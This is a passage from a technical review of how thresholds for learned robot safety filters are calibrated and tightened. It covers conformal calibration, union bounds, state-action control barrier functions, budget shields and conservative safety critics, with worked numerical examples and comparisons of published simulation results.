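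The algorithm's last step is calibration. The ideal threshold is the lowest V̂ of any state from which the learned policy fails, because every state with a lower V̂ is safe. Finding it exactly would take infinitely many runs, so the algorithm samples N states with V̂ below zero and finds the lowest V̂ among those that fail. It then tries a series of thresholds between that value and zero, and calculates the failure rate that the observed failures support for each. The published procedure draws its sample once and does not correct for trying several thresholds.

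The theorem behind the procedure also needs a correction. It defines the error rate as the share of sampled states that fail. With no failures, this share is zero and the sum in the theorem has no terms, so even a single successful run would support any claim. The proof instead uses (k+1)/(N+1) for k failures among N sampled states. Using this rate in the theorem gives the correct condition and the requirement of 688 runs.

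A more important problem is getting the outcomes, because somebody has to run the learned policy from a state to find out whether it fails from there. The logs only record what happened under the old policy, and the problem setup forbids any further interaction with the environment. Tayal and colleagues do not explain how they obtained the outcomes, and they do not report N or the failure rate and confidence they used. All their test environments are simulators, where extra runs are easy. For a real robot with only logs, the engineers would have to estimate the outcomes from the old policy's data, and the mismatch between the policies would be a problem again.

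They tested the method on a simulated boat avoiding two obstacles in a river and on five simulated robots with a speed limit. The calibrated threshold was 0 for the boat and three of the robots, so calibration changed nothing there. It was −0.07 for the one-legged hopper and −0.04 for the two-legged walker. They report the results with and without calibration only in a bar chart. With calibration, the published algorithm returns the same policy as without it, along with a smaller set of states that it certifies as safe.

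The boat had no collisions from 500 random starting positions, so the failure rate is at most 1.4% with 99.9% confidence. This is good evidence for the policy, but it does not come from the calibration.

*Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) gives a clearer comparison. Kim, Sharpless and colleagues simulated three cars avoiding one another and calibrated the threshold on three million runs. With the original threshold, 0.8%, 1.4% and 2.2% of runs at three levels of aggressiveness ended in a collision from a start that the value function had rated safe. With the shifted threshold, no such runs occurred, but safe runs from a start rated unsafe rose from none to 6.8%, 12% and 16% of all runs.

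In these runs, a filter corrected an ordinary controller, whereas the calibration runs used the learned safety policy alone. Under that policy, no such collisions occurred even before the shift, and the shift's only effect was to raise the share of wrongly rejected runs from 0.4% to between 7.4% and 11.2%. The shift therefore helped in a setting that the guarantee does not directly cover.

### Ensembles of safety filters

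Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, studied using a calibrated threshold to control the switch to a fallback policy. In their simulation, a car must overtake one vehicle while another approaches. The ordinary controller ignores both vehicles, and it collided or left the road in 23 of 50 trials. The researchers trained five safety value functions that differed only in their random starting weights, each with its own fallback policy.

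To calibrate them, they sampled 10,000 states, each from a separate run, and ran the fallback policy from each one. Each state's score was the amount by which the value function overestimated safety, or zero if it did not. At α = 0.06, the five offsets ranged from 0.87 to 2.37. The filter switches to the fallback policy when the predicted value of the next state minus the offset is zero or below.

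| Filter | Offset | Violations in 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.61 | 4 |
| Model 2 | 2.37 | 11 |
| Model 3 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Model 4 | 1.04 | 2 |
| Model 5 | 1.16 | 3 |
| All five, choosing a fallback at every step | – | 2 |
| All five, keeping one fallback until the danger passes | – | 3 |

The model with the largest offset had the most violations. Lowering α, which tightens the threshold, did not reliably reduce violations either. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that fifty trials are too few to rule out chance, and that with a tighter threshold the fallback policy takes over earlier, in states that were rare in its training. Changing the threshold also undermines the guarantee, because it changes which states the car reaches. They collected the calibration states with a threshold of zero, so the scores from those states are not exchangeable with scores from runs at a different threshold.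 Weighted and adaptive forms of calibration try to correct for such shifts.

The ensemble allows the ordinary controller to act if at least one of the five calibrated values is above zero. The decision therefore depends on the most optimistic model, and the ensemble's error rate could be as high as 30%, the sum of the five models' 6% error rates. In the trials, the ensemble still did better than the average model, which had about four violations, and about as well as the best model. The difference between one and two violations in 50 trials means little, since two violations are compatible with a true rate of up to 12% at 95% confidence.

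The second stage of their method is more reliable. They fix the complete filter, run it from fresh starting states and count the runs with a violation. If k of N runs have a violation, they describe the probability of a safe run by a Beta(N−k, k+1) distribution, whose fifth percentile is the exact binomial lower limit at 95% confidence. The ensemble had violations in two of 50 runs, which gives a lower limit of 88%. The test covers the system as it will run, including any harm from switching too early.

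### Few missed dangers and few bad acceptances

Conformal calibration can guarantee a limit on the share of unsafe cases that the filter accepts, or on the share of accepted cases that are unsafe. These guarantees sound alike but are different.

Suppose a filter checks 1,000 proposed manoeuvres, of which 100 are unsafe. It misses 5% of the unsafe ones and accepts 80% of the safe ones. It then accepts 5 unsafe and 720 safe manoeuvres, so 5/725, or about 0.7%, of the accepted ones are unsafe. The gap between this filter's two error rates, 5% and 0.7%, depends on how common unsafe manoeuvres are and how many of the safe ones it accepts.

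| Unsafe cases overall | Unsafe cases accepted | Safe cases accepted | Unsafe among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 80% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 5% | 80% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |

The filter in the third row accepts 5% of all cases at random. It misses few unsafe cases, but a case it accepts is just as likely to be unsafe as any other. The last filter accepts everything, so it misses every unsafe case, even though only 0.5% of the cases it accepts are unsafe.

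Feldman and colleagues give the first guarantee. People watched a robot's runs and stopped those that looked unsafe, and a warning system was calibrated using only the states at which they stopped them. The system misses at most a chosen share of future unsafe runs. In a simulated test, a quadcopter crashed in 52% of its flights without the system. Calibrating on 25 crashes with an allowed miss rate of 20% limits crashes without a warning to about 10% of all flights (0.2 × 52%). With 25 crashes, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%.

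An experiment on a real robot arm shows that the first guarantee can imply little about the second. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had the arm tilt an opaque bottle, either empty or full of rice, without spilling. One version of the filter used only a camera, which cannot show whether the bottle is full, and the other also used a touch sensor. They calibrated both on 50 spills, with an allowed miss rate of 12%. With a full bottle, the filters then accepted the pouring motion in 7 of 50 trials, or 14%, close to the allowed rate. With an empty bottle, the camera-only filter accepted it in 9 of 50 trials and the filter with touch in 30 of 50.

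With half the bottles full, 7 of the 16 motions that the camera-only filter accepted were spills (44%), compared with 7 of 37 (19%) for the filter with touch. If only one bottle in ten were full, the shares would be about 8% and 2.5%, although both filters have the same miss rate in every case.

For a threshold that decides which actions a robot may take, the second guarantee is closer to what the engineers want. Level-set verification provides it directly, because the sample consists of accepted states. But this guarantee depends on how common unsafe manoeuvres are. If the robot moves from a quiet warehouse to a busy one and the share of unsafe manoeuvres rises from 10% to 50%, the unsafe share among accepted manoeuvres rises from 0.7% to 5.9% with the same filter. The miss rate stays the same if the new dangers are of the same kind as the old ones.

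### Where the average hides the danger

Both guarantees are averages over cases, so, like an average bound on the error in Q̂, they can hold even when a rare state or action is far more dangerous than average.

A filter makes this problem worse because it intervenes only when the next state would fall below the threshold. The ordinary controller runs until then, so nearly all handovers to the fallback policy happen close to the threshold. Suppose the states in this narrow band make up 2% of the accepted set, and the fallback policy fails from 40% of them but never fails elsewhere. The failure rate in a random sample of accepted states is then 0.8%, so the filter meets a 1% limit, even though about 40% of handovers in use could end in a crash.

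Engineers can close this gap by testing complete deliveries with the filter switched on, as in the second stage of Tabbara and colleagues. If 135 test deliveries finish without a collision, that is enough to show with 99.9% confidence that the robot meets its limit of d = 0.05. This result applies to the average delivery from the tested starting states and doesn't require an accurate Q-function. It doesn't identify which deliveries are dangerous, and any change to the threshold requires new test runs.

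Level-set verification also does not locate the remaining unsafe states. It limits only their share, so they may lie along the edge of the accepted set or deep inside it. Shifting the threshold moves the whole boundary by the same amount in predicted value. If the predicted clearance is 60 cm too high beside one pillar and correct everywhere else, excluding the unsafe states there can reduce the robot's usable clearance by 60 cm in every aisle.

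Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026) make this objection about a simulated drone race in *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*. The curves of equal predicted value have regular shapes in common situations, so switching to a different curve is a reasonable correction, but in rarer situations they are irregular and none follows the true boundary well. Their method instead relearns the boundary from new test runs, concentrated where the current prediction is close to zero.

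Choosing test states this way breaks exchangeability, because each choice depends on earlier results. The method therefore uses a separate random sample to calibrate the rule that picks the next state. This gives a bound on how often the final prediction is wrong about whether a state is safe. The bound gives rejecting a safe state the same weight as accepting an unsafe one.

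## How far must the threshold be lowered, and what is then guaranteed?

Engineers lower the threshold from d to d − ε, whichever method supplies the confidence radius ε. A short proof shows that the guarantee then holds for one action chosen in advance. That proof is not enough for a working filter, which checks many actions at every step of the run.

### The tightening lemma

Fix a state s and an action a before collecting any data, so that Q(s,a) ≤ Q̂(s,a) + ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If this bound holds and the action passes the tightened threshold, then

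Q(s,a) ≤ Q̂(s,a) + ε ≤ (d − ε) + ε = d.

An action with a true risk above d can therefore pass only if the bound fails, which happens with probability at most δ. This guarantee does not limit the share of dangerous actions among those that pass.

The selection effect from the blind corner returns when there are many actions to choose from. If 100 state-action pairs all have a true risk just above 0.05, and each pair's 95% limit fails independently 5% of the time, the probability that at least one pair passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

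The filter needs all 100 bounds to hold at once. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, so it is enough to allow each bound a failure probability of δ/100, or 0.0005. This correction is called the union bound, and it does not require the errors to be independent. With 1,000 test runs for each pair, Hoeffding's radius becomes

ε = √(ln(100/0.05)/(2 × 1000)) ≈ 0.062.

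The tightened threshold is 0.05 − 0.062 = −0.012. No estimated probability is negative, so the filter rejects every action, even one that never led to a collision in its 1,000 runs.

The exact binomial limit avoids this result. At the same corrected level of 0.0005, it allows any pair with at most 28 collisions in 1,000 runs, compared with about 38 for a single pair chosen in advance. The correction grows slowly because Hoeffding's radius depends on the logarithm of the number of pairs. Going from 100 pairs to 10,000 raises the radius only from 0.062 to 0.078. Most of the effort goes into testing, since 100 pairs with 1,000 runs each take 100,000 runs. The correction also has to include every pair the filter might ever check, not just those it meets in one delivery.

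### One margin or many

A uniform bound has to hold for all pairs at once, but the radius can still differ between pairs. Suppose the engineers tested driving straight down the main aisle 100,000 times and reversing out of a side aisle ten times. With the correction for 100 pairs, the radii are 0.006 and 0.62. A single margin has to be as large as the largest radius, so it would rule out everything. If the filter instead checks

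Q̂(s,a) + ε(s,a) ≤ d,

it can allow driving in the main aisle up to an estimated risk of 0.044 and still reject the untested manoeuvre. The proof of the lemma is the same for each pair.

Varying margins make the filter favour familiar actions, which is usually sensible but can do harm in an emergency. Careful operators seldom brake hard, so the logs contain few examples of hard braking and its radius is large. The filter may then reject hard braking when the robot needs it. Engineers can avoid this by testing the fallback policy separately and more often than anything else.

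### Twenty correct checks and a 64% chance of failure

Suppose Q has no estimation error. The task policy proposes driving on at full speed, which carries a 5% chance of a collision in that step. Q is the probability of a collision if the robot takes this action and then brakes to a stop. Braking always works, so Q = 0.05 and the action passes. At the next step the task policy proposes driving on again, and the action passes again with Q = 0.05. After 20 such steps, the probability that the robot has collided is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

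Every check was correct, but Q is calculated as if the robot brakes after this action, while the robot actually keeps driving. If Q were calculated for the robot's actual behaviour with the filter on, its value at the first step would be 0.64 and the filter would reject the action. But that Q depends on the filter's later decisions, which depend on Q. Engineers often avoid this circularity by using the Q-function of a fixed fallback policy, but they then need another way to limit the risk of the whole run.

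The simplest way to set the threshold is to divide the limit on total risk equally among the steps. If each of 20 allowed actions has Q ≤ 0.0025, the total risk is at most 0.05, because the probability of any collision is at most the sum of the risks at each step. For a delivery of 400 steps, the threshold falls to 0.000125. To show with 95% confidence that a single state-action pair meets this threshold, the engineers would need about 24,000 runs without a collision.

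Worst-case margins avoid the division. If the safety margin value assumes the worst disturbance within known bounds, an action that passes the threshold leaves a safe continuation whichever of these disturbances occurs. The same is true at the next step, so no risk accumulates. If the margin includes a uniform bound on the estimation error, the failure probability δ of that bound applies once to the entire run, since the same bound covers every step. But the engineers have to bound the disturbances, such as how fast a forklift can come round the corner. If the disturbance bound is too low, the guarantee does not apply, and if it is very high, the robot may be unable to pass any doorway.

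### Spending a budget

If harm comes in small amounts that add up, such as scraped shelves, the filter can start with a budget K, subtract each cost as it occurs, and compare the predicted future cost with what is left. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use this method for policies that adapt to a new task from their recent experience without changing their weights.

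Their safety Q-function works on a latent state, which is a learned numerical summary of the current state and the history. An ensemble of networks estimates the future cost, and Q̂⁺ is the highest of the estimates. If k is the remaining budget, the margin of an action is m(a) = k − Q̂⁺(s,a), and the margin of the state, M, is the margin of its cheapest action. Kwon and colleagues prove that after an action a,

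M(next) ≥ m(a) − u − Lρ.

Here u is the amount by which Q̂⁺(s,a) falls short of this step's cost plus the lowest estimate at the predicted next latent state. The prediction is off by at most ρ, and L bounds how fast the estimates change with the latent state. The proof replaces the next budget with k minus the step's cost, then splits the next margin into the current margin, the critic's error, and the effect of the prediction error.

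For example, suppose 10 units remain and the chosen action is predicted to use 8 in total, so its margin is 2. The step uses 1 unit, which leaves 9, and the lowest prediction for any action in the next state is 7.5, so the new margin is 1.5. The margin fell by 0.5, which is the error in the original prediction. It should have been 1 + 7.5 = 8.5.

This yields a guarantee for the whole run if the filter allows only actions with m(a) ≥ 0. With a perfect critic, every allowed action then leads to a state where another action is allowed, and the run ends within budget. If the error u + Lρ is at most e at each step, and the filter takes the action that uses the least budget whenever none passes, a run of 400 steps can exceed the budget by at most 400e. Lowering the filter's budget by 400e therefore restores the guarantee. For example, if e = 0.01 and the real budget is 10, the filter's budget must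 be set to 6.

Kwon and colleagues mostly use a softer rule, because a strict cut-off is sensitive to errors in the critic. They multiply each candidate action's weight by exp(−x), where x is the amount by which its predicted cost exceeds the limit. An action keeps 37% of its weight if it exceeds the limit by 1 unit, and 5% if it exceeds it by 3. If all candidates exceed the limit by the same amount, the factors cancel and the shield has no effect. Their bound for a whole episode therefore includes another error term, the predicted cost of the action taken minus that of the action with the lowest predicted cost. They state that their analysis does not certify the safety of the running system.

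Kwon and colleagues compared the shielded policy with the safe-learning method it builds on in five simulated tasks. In a grid world with hidden obstacles, the average cost fell from 1.66 to 0.87 and the return rose from 0.62 to 0.90. For a four-legged robot with a speed limit, cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34 and return rose from 248 to 324. For a two-legged runner, cost fell from 1.84 to 0.35, but return also fell, from 253 to 154. Errors in predicting the latent state were largest in that task, which they consider a plausible reason why the policy was too cautious.

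These results show a better trade-off between cost and reward, but they are weak evidence that the shield enforces a budget. In the two vehicle tasks, the budgets ranged from 10 to 50, and the unshielded policy's average cost after the first few episodes was already well below that, at 4.0 and 2.95. The shielded policy exceeded its budget when the budget was close to zero, where small errors matter most. Its networks were also trained on additional prediction tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shield.

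Subtracting past costs from the budget does not help with a single catastrophic failure. If the only cost is a collision, the remaining budget stays at 0.05 until the first collision, so the filter allows another 5% risk at every step, as in the example with the 64% risk. The engineers would have to subtract the predicted risk of each step instead. After a step with a 1% chance of collision, 4% would remain for the rest of the delivery. If the amounts subtracted are never below the true risks and total at most 0.05, the risk of the whole delivery is at most 0.05.

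### Comparing an action with the fallback

Instead of asking whether an action's risk is below a fixed limit, a filter can ask how much riskier it is than handing over to the fallback policy right away. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, define the advantage

A(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − Q̂(s,μ),

where μ is the fallback policy and Q̂(s,μ) is the average estimate for the actions it would take in s. The fallback takes over whenever A is above a threshold η. In the example with 20 steps, driving on has a risk of 0.05 and braking has none. The advantage is 0.05, so with η = 0 the filter brakes at the first step.

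The guarantee depends on a condition called σ-admissibility. Q̂ has to lie between 0 and γ, and for every safe state and every action

Q̂(s,a) + σ ≥ c(s,a) + γ E[Q̂(s′,μ)].

In other words, the Bellman residual for the fallback policy is never above σ. It may be as negative as it likes, because an estimate that is too high is harmless here. To get from this to the whole run, move the last term to the other side, so that

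c(s,a) ≤ Q̂(s,a) − γ E[Q̂(s′,μ)] + σ.

Now discount these inequalities and add them up along a run of the filtered policy. The term that each step subtracts for the next state joins the next step's Q̂ to form an advantage. What remains is

expected cost ≤ Q̂(s₀,μ) + E[Σ γᵗ(A(sₜ,aₜ) + σ)].

Every allowed action has an advantage of at most η, and when the fallback acts, its advantage averages zero. The sum is therefore at most (σ + η)/(1 − γ), which gives

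expected cost ≤ Q̂(s₀,μ) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ).

This holds for the whole run and for any task policy. The fallback also needs to be safe only from the starting states. In a state where the fallback would fail, a plain threshold on Q rejects every action and hands control to the fallback anyway. The advantage rule lets the task policy take a different action, provided that action is not estimated to be worse than the fallback's.

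But the bound is very sensitive to estimation error. Wagener and colleagues show that if an estimate differs from an admissible Q̂ by at most ε everywhere, σ grows by up to (1 + γ)ε. At γ = 0.99, this adds up to 199ε to the bound. A uniform error of 0.01 can therefore add 1.99 to a bound on a probability, and keeping the increase to 0.01 requires an error of at most 0.00005. Even in their small illustrative example, with γ = 0.9, σ = 0.25 and η = 0.05, the bound adds 3 to the probability.

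Adding a fixed safety margin to every estimate does not help, because it leaves the advantages unchanged. The engineers need a Q̂ that is at least as large as its own one-step target, and Wagener and colleagues suggest obtaining one with pessimistic methods that learn from fixed data.

They use the filter mainly for training. Whenever the fallback takes over, the learner's episode ends with a penalty, so the policy learns to avoid the actions that trigger it. The trained policy can then run without the filter, and the bound on its cost grows only by its shortfall from the best possible return in this modified task. They report that in simulated robot tasks, training produced only a small fraction of the unsafe runs that standard methods did, and the final policies performed competitively.

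### Something must remain allowed

With η ≥ 0, the advantage rule also ensures that at least one action always passes, because the action with the lowest estimate never has a positive advantage. A fixed threshold does not ensure this. A filter is recursively feasible if, after every allowed action, some action passes in the next state.

Even with an exact Q-function, the filter can allow an action that leads to a state where no action is allowed. Suppose the robot wants to enter a narrow aisle. Nine times out of ten the aisle is clear and there is no further risk. One time in ten a forklift is coming the other way, and every remaining action has a risk of 0.4. The risk of entering is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the filter allows it. But if the forklift is there, the filter then rejects every action.

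Estimation errors cause more dead ends. For example, the only safe action may have a true risk of 0.03 but an estimated risk of 0.045, so it fails a tightened threshold of 0.04. Lowering the threshold further protects against dangerous actions but makes it more likely that safe ones are rejected too. The margin must therefore be large enough to exclude dangerous actions but small enough that a safe action can still pass.

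He, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *State-action control barrier functions*, work out how far the threshold must be lowered for systems without randomness. Their state-action control barrier function is a Q-function with a threshold of zero, together with a set of safe states. Each state in the set satisfies the constraint and has at least one action with Q ≤ 0, and any such action leads to a state in the set. A system that starts in the set and only takes actions with Q ≤ 0 therefore never leaves it.

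If a learned Q̂ with error at most Δ everywhere replaces Q and the threshold stays at zero, the system may violate the constraint by up to Δ. Designing Q for a constraint that is stricter by at least Δ keeps the system within the original one. Both results assume that the filter always finds an action that passes the threshold, which neither design ensures.

To ensure it, He and colleagues require that every safe state has an action with Q ≤ −λ, so that the system can always move some way into the interior of the set. The filter allows an action if Q̂ ≤ −λ + Δ. The good action passes, because its estimate is at most Δ above its true value. And any action that passes satisfies

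Q ≤ Q̂ + Δ ≤ −λ + 2Δ,

which is at most zero if λ ≥ 2Δ. The error thus counts twice, once for each job. At λ = 2Δ the threshold is −Δ, which is the usual d − ε with d = 0, but now the system also needs a good action that clears the limit by 2Δ.

They tested this on a simulated pendulum between two elastic walls. The filters corrected three controllers in runs from 551 starting states close to the edge of the safe set, where mistakes are hardest to undo. The table gives the share of runs that stayed safe for 50 steps.

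| Filter | Imitation of a planner | Reinforcement learning | Linear controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 36.7% | 57.0% |
| Threshold zero | 70.1% | 47.2% | 65.5% |
| Stricter constraint | 98.7% | 98.7% | 92.9% |
| Good action at −λ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The filter without a margin helped only a little, which shows how much small errors matter near the boundary. With 551 successes in 551 trials, the failure rate from such states is at most about 0.5% at 95% confidence.

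In all these runs Q̂ was a quadratic function of the action, so the filter could find the best passing action in about a millisecond. With an unrestricted neural network and the same kind of margin, only 92% to 97% of the runs were safe. He and colleagues attribute this to the optimiser, which did not always find a good solution. However, restricting Q̂ to quadratic functions can make Δ larger and so require a larger λ.

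### Raising the threshold and shrinking the safe region

The 2023 method needs a model of the system to compute Q. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, instead learn Q from recorded transitions and an expert controller that is safe from some set of states. Their filter has a higher threshold than before, but they tighten the constraint on the states by enough to compensate.

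They learn a function q(s) that is at most zero in the safe states, together with Q̂. The expert's action should have Q̂ ≤ βq(s), where β is between 0 and 1, and the value of q at the next state should never exceed Q̂. Suppose both conditions hold up to an error of ε, and let

w = 2ε/(1 − β).

Take any state with q ≤ w. The expert's action then has

Q̂ ≤ βw + ε = ε(1 + β)/(1 − β).

The engineers use this value as the threshold, so the expert's action always passes. Any other action that passes leads to a state where q is at most the threshold plus ε, which equals w. The system therefore stays in the region where q ≤ w and always has an allowed action. This region extends beyond the nominal safe set, but if q exceeds the original constraint function by at least w everywhere, every state in the region still satisfies the original constraint.

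In a test of the method on a simulated vehicle among obstacles, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.083 give a threshold of 0.10 and w = 0.18, so tightening the constraint by 0.2 is enough. The required tightening grows quickly with β. At β = 0.8, the same ε would need a tightening of 0.83, which no state can satisfy, because the vehicle's speed must lie between 0 and 1 and no speed is more than 0.5 away from both limits.

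The weak point is the evidence for ε. The conditions held at all training samples with ε = 0.083, and He and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to extend this to the whole continuous region "with high confidence". But the proof needs the conditions to hold at every point, and a statistical test on samples can only limit the share of points where a condition fails. The test also used the points the network was trained on, which makes the result look better than it would on new ones.

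The proof does not cover the other version, which learns Q̂ by reinforcement learning without an expert. That version has β = 1, which would make w infinite, and repeated updates without a discount may not keep the learning error bounded.

### When the robot misjudges its own state

Even a perfect Q-function gives the wrong answer if it receives the wrong state. Suppose the risk of an action is 0.02 when the robot is one metre from a pillar and 0.05 when it is 92 cm away. If the robot can misjudge its distance by 8 cm, the filter has to assume the higher risk. In general it should check every state s′ that fits the observation and allow the action only if

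max over s′ of [Q̂(s′,a) + ε(s′,a)] ≤ d.

For a safety margin value, where higher is safer, the minimum replaces the maximum and the radius is subtracted. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, apply this minimum to the clearance from obstacles before computing the safety value. If the estimated position can be off by up to r, this enlarges every obstacle by r.

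The value of r comes from conformal calibration. Each test run is scored by its largest estimation error at any sampling time, and with 500 runs and an allowed error rate of 5%, r is the 476th smallest score. Because each score covers a complete run, the error in a new run is at most r at all sampling times with probability at least 95%. The rest of the method assumes the worst disturbance within fixed bounds, so it adds no further probability of failure. The true state is therefore guaranteed to stay safe for the whole five seconds with probability at least 95%.

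In Jahanshahi and Chen's simulation, an object moves between round obstacles of radius 2, with noisy measurements of its position and none of its velocity. The calibrated radius is 0.074. The error can also grow between measurements, and the proof requires a limit on how fast. They use 0.0146 per second, but in their equations the disturbance alone can change the velocity error by 0.1 per second in each direction. The equations imply a limit of about 0.47 per second, which would raise the radius at the end of each interval from about 0.0745 to 0.084. The correction is small because the measurements are only 0.02 seconds apart. They report that safety in the simulation still exceeded 95%.

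The calibration runs need the true state, which the engineers might get from cameras in a test hall. Changing r changes the filter, so the engineers generally have to recalibrate with each new filter until r stops changing. In this example, this recalibration is unnecessary because the control input cancels out of the estimation error.

If ε can also fail, the two failure probabilities add up. If each is 5%, the filter's guarantee holds with probability at least 90%. Some observations also fit very different states. In the experiment by Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, the camera image of an opaque bottle fits both an empty and a full bottle, so the worst-case rule must treat every bottle as full.

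### Proving the filter correct

All these margins compensate for an unknown difference between Q̂ and Q. Formal verification, which proves a property for every state in a region, can avoid estimating that difference. For a system without randomness, engineers can check directly whether Q̂ meets the conditions for a state-action control barrier function. Every state in the proposed set must satisfy the constraint and have an action that passes the threshold, and every passing action must lead to a state in the set. If these conditions hold, the filter is safe even where Q̂ is far from Q. For example, doubling every value of Q̂ would not change which actions pass a threshold of zero.

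A program can attempt such a proof by dividing the states and actions into small boxes. For each box it computes limits on the network's output and on the next state, and it splits the box further if these limits are too loose to decide whether the condition holds. It can also check a grid of points and use a known limit on how fast the function changes. If a condition's value changes by at most 10 per metre and the program checks it every centimetre, the value at any point differs from the nearest checked value by at most 0.05, which the engineers can add as a margin. Li and colleagues designed their Q-filters with formal verification in mind.

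A successful proof has no failure probability δ, unlike a statistical margin, and it covers rare states that an average can hide. But the work grows very quickly with the number of variables. The vehicle in the 2025 study has four state variables and two controls, so a grid with 100 values for each has 10¹² points. He et al. also object that it is hard to find a useful limit on how fast a neural network's output changes, and harder still to find one for a system with unknown equations.

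The proof also requires a model of where each action leads. Engineers who have only logs must estimate this model from them, which reintroduces statistical error. If a forklift may come out of any doorway at any speed, no set of states that includes a moving robot in a doorway satisfies the proof's conditions, so the proof cannot guarantee safety in those states.

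## What does the lowered threshold cost, and is a pessimistic Q-function cheaper?

A lowered threshold excludes some behaviour that is within the original limit. When the limit applies to a whole policy, there is a simple bound on the lost reward. The alternative is to leave the threshold at d and train the Q-function to overestimate danger, in the hope that the overestimate will be largest where errors are likely.

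### The price of tightening

Suppose the robot's best policy within the limit of d = 0.05 has a collision risk of 0.05 and earns an average reward of 10 per delivery. The safest policy has a risk of 0.01 and earns 6. The slack, which is the difference between d and the safest policy's risk, is 0.04. If the engineers lower the limit by ε = 0.01, the best policy no longer qualifies.

They can still mix the two policies. Before each delivery, the robot picks the safest policy with probability p and the best one otherwise. Its average risk is then

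(1 − p)d + p(d − slack) = d − p × slack,

which equals the lowered limit d − ε when p = ε/slack. The mixture gives up a fraction p of the reward advantage of the best policy over the safest. The best policy under the lowered limit earns at least as much as the mixture, so

reward lost ≤ (ε/slack) × (best reward − safest policy's reward).

For the robot, the fraction is 0.01/0.04, or a quarter, so it loses at most 1 of the 10 points. It may lose less, for instance if it can meet the new limit by taking corners slightly slower.

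A single policy that randomises its actions in each state can replace the coin toss. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, describe a policy by how often it visits each state-action pair. Reward and cost are then weighted sums of these frequencies. Mixing two policies averages their frequencies, and a single policy can reproduce that average. It also follows that each further reduction of the limit lowers the best achievable reward by at least as much as the previous reduction of the same size.

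The bound of a quarter assumes that the engineers can recognise every policy with a true risk of 0.04 or less. If their estimates can also be 0.01 too high, the error counts twice, as in He and colleagues' filter. Only policies with a true risk of at most 0.03 are certain to pass, so the possible loss doubles to half the advantage.

When ε equals the slack, only the safest policy is left, and the robot loses the whole advantage. When ε exceeds the slack, no policy qualifies, even though several may be safe. The engineers then need more data, a higher limit d, or a safer policy to fall back on. Making the safest policy safer helps even if the robot rarely uses it, because it increases the slack, and the robot then loses less of its advantage for the same ε.

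### Why a small slack needs more data

If the full advantage is worth 1, the engineers can lower the limit by at most about g × slack while keeping the lost reward below g. With g = 0.1 and a slack of 0.04, they can lower it by at most about 0.004. Statistical errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so the data needed grow in proportion to 1/(g² × slack²). *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves a bound with this scaling, using a tightening of g × slack/32. Halving the slack quadruples the data needed, as in the lower bound of Lu and Yi.

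Bai and colleagues tighten the constraint in the same way. Their algorithm, which needs a simulator, avoids violations with a number of samples that grows as 1/g², compared with 1/g⁵ for the best earlier method without violations. Both rates assume a fixed slack. Engineers may not know the slack in advance, and the algorithm in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) does not require it as an input if training is long enough, although the guarantees still depend on the slack.

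Without slack, no method can ensure zero violations in general. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves this with an example in which exactly one policy meets the constraint. That policy depends on an unknown yes-or-no property of each of many states, and getting any one of them wrong violates the constraint.

An action filter can reduce performance much more than these bounds suggest, because it cannot average risk across deliveries. Suppose the only way to the packing station leads around a corner with a risk of 0.045. A policy-level limit of 0.04 still lets the robot make most of its deliveries, but a filter with the same threshold blocks the corner every time, so the robot delivers nothing.

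### Training the critic to overestimate danger

If only a few actions have uncertain estimates, it is wasteful to lower the threshold for all of them. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, developed a training method that makes reward estimates pessimistic, mostly for actions that are rare in the data. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, reversed the sign to make a safety critic overestimate the probability of failure. Their critic minimises

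κ × [average Q̂ over recorded actions − average Q̂ over the policy's actions] + ½ × (mean squared Bellman residual).

The bracket rewards the critic for raising the estimates of actions the current policy would take and lowering those of recorded actions. The last term keeps the estimates close to the observed costs, and κ sets the balance. (Both papers call this weight α.)

For a table of states and actions, we can work out the effect exactly. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the current policy takes action a, and D(a|s) the share of a among the records of state s. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

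Q̂(s,a) = one-step target + κ × [π(a|s)/D(a|s) − 1].

Suppose the operator took the corner fast in 10% of the records, the new policy does so half the time, and κ = 0.01. The estimate for fast driving then rises by 0.01 × (0.5/0.1 − 1) = 0.04, and the estimate for slow driving falls by about 0.004.

| | Slow | Fast | Average over the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the data | 90% | 10% | – |
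| Share under the new policy | 50% | 50% | – |
| Added to the estimate | −0.004 | +0.040 | +0.018 |
| Added without the term for recorded actions | +0.006 | +0.050 | +0.028 |

An action passes the filter if its true risk plus the added amount is at most d. The pessimistic critic therefore has the same effect as setting a different threshold for each action. If we count only this one step, the threshold at the corner is 0.01 for fast driving and 0.054 for slow driving.

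### What the pessimism guarantees

The added amount is never negative when averaged over the policy's own actions. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this average, apart from the weight κ, as the Pearson χ² divergence, which measures how far the policy differs from the data and is zero if the two agree. If κ is large enough, then with high probability the average estimate in a state is an upper bound on the policy's true risk there.

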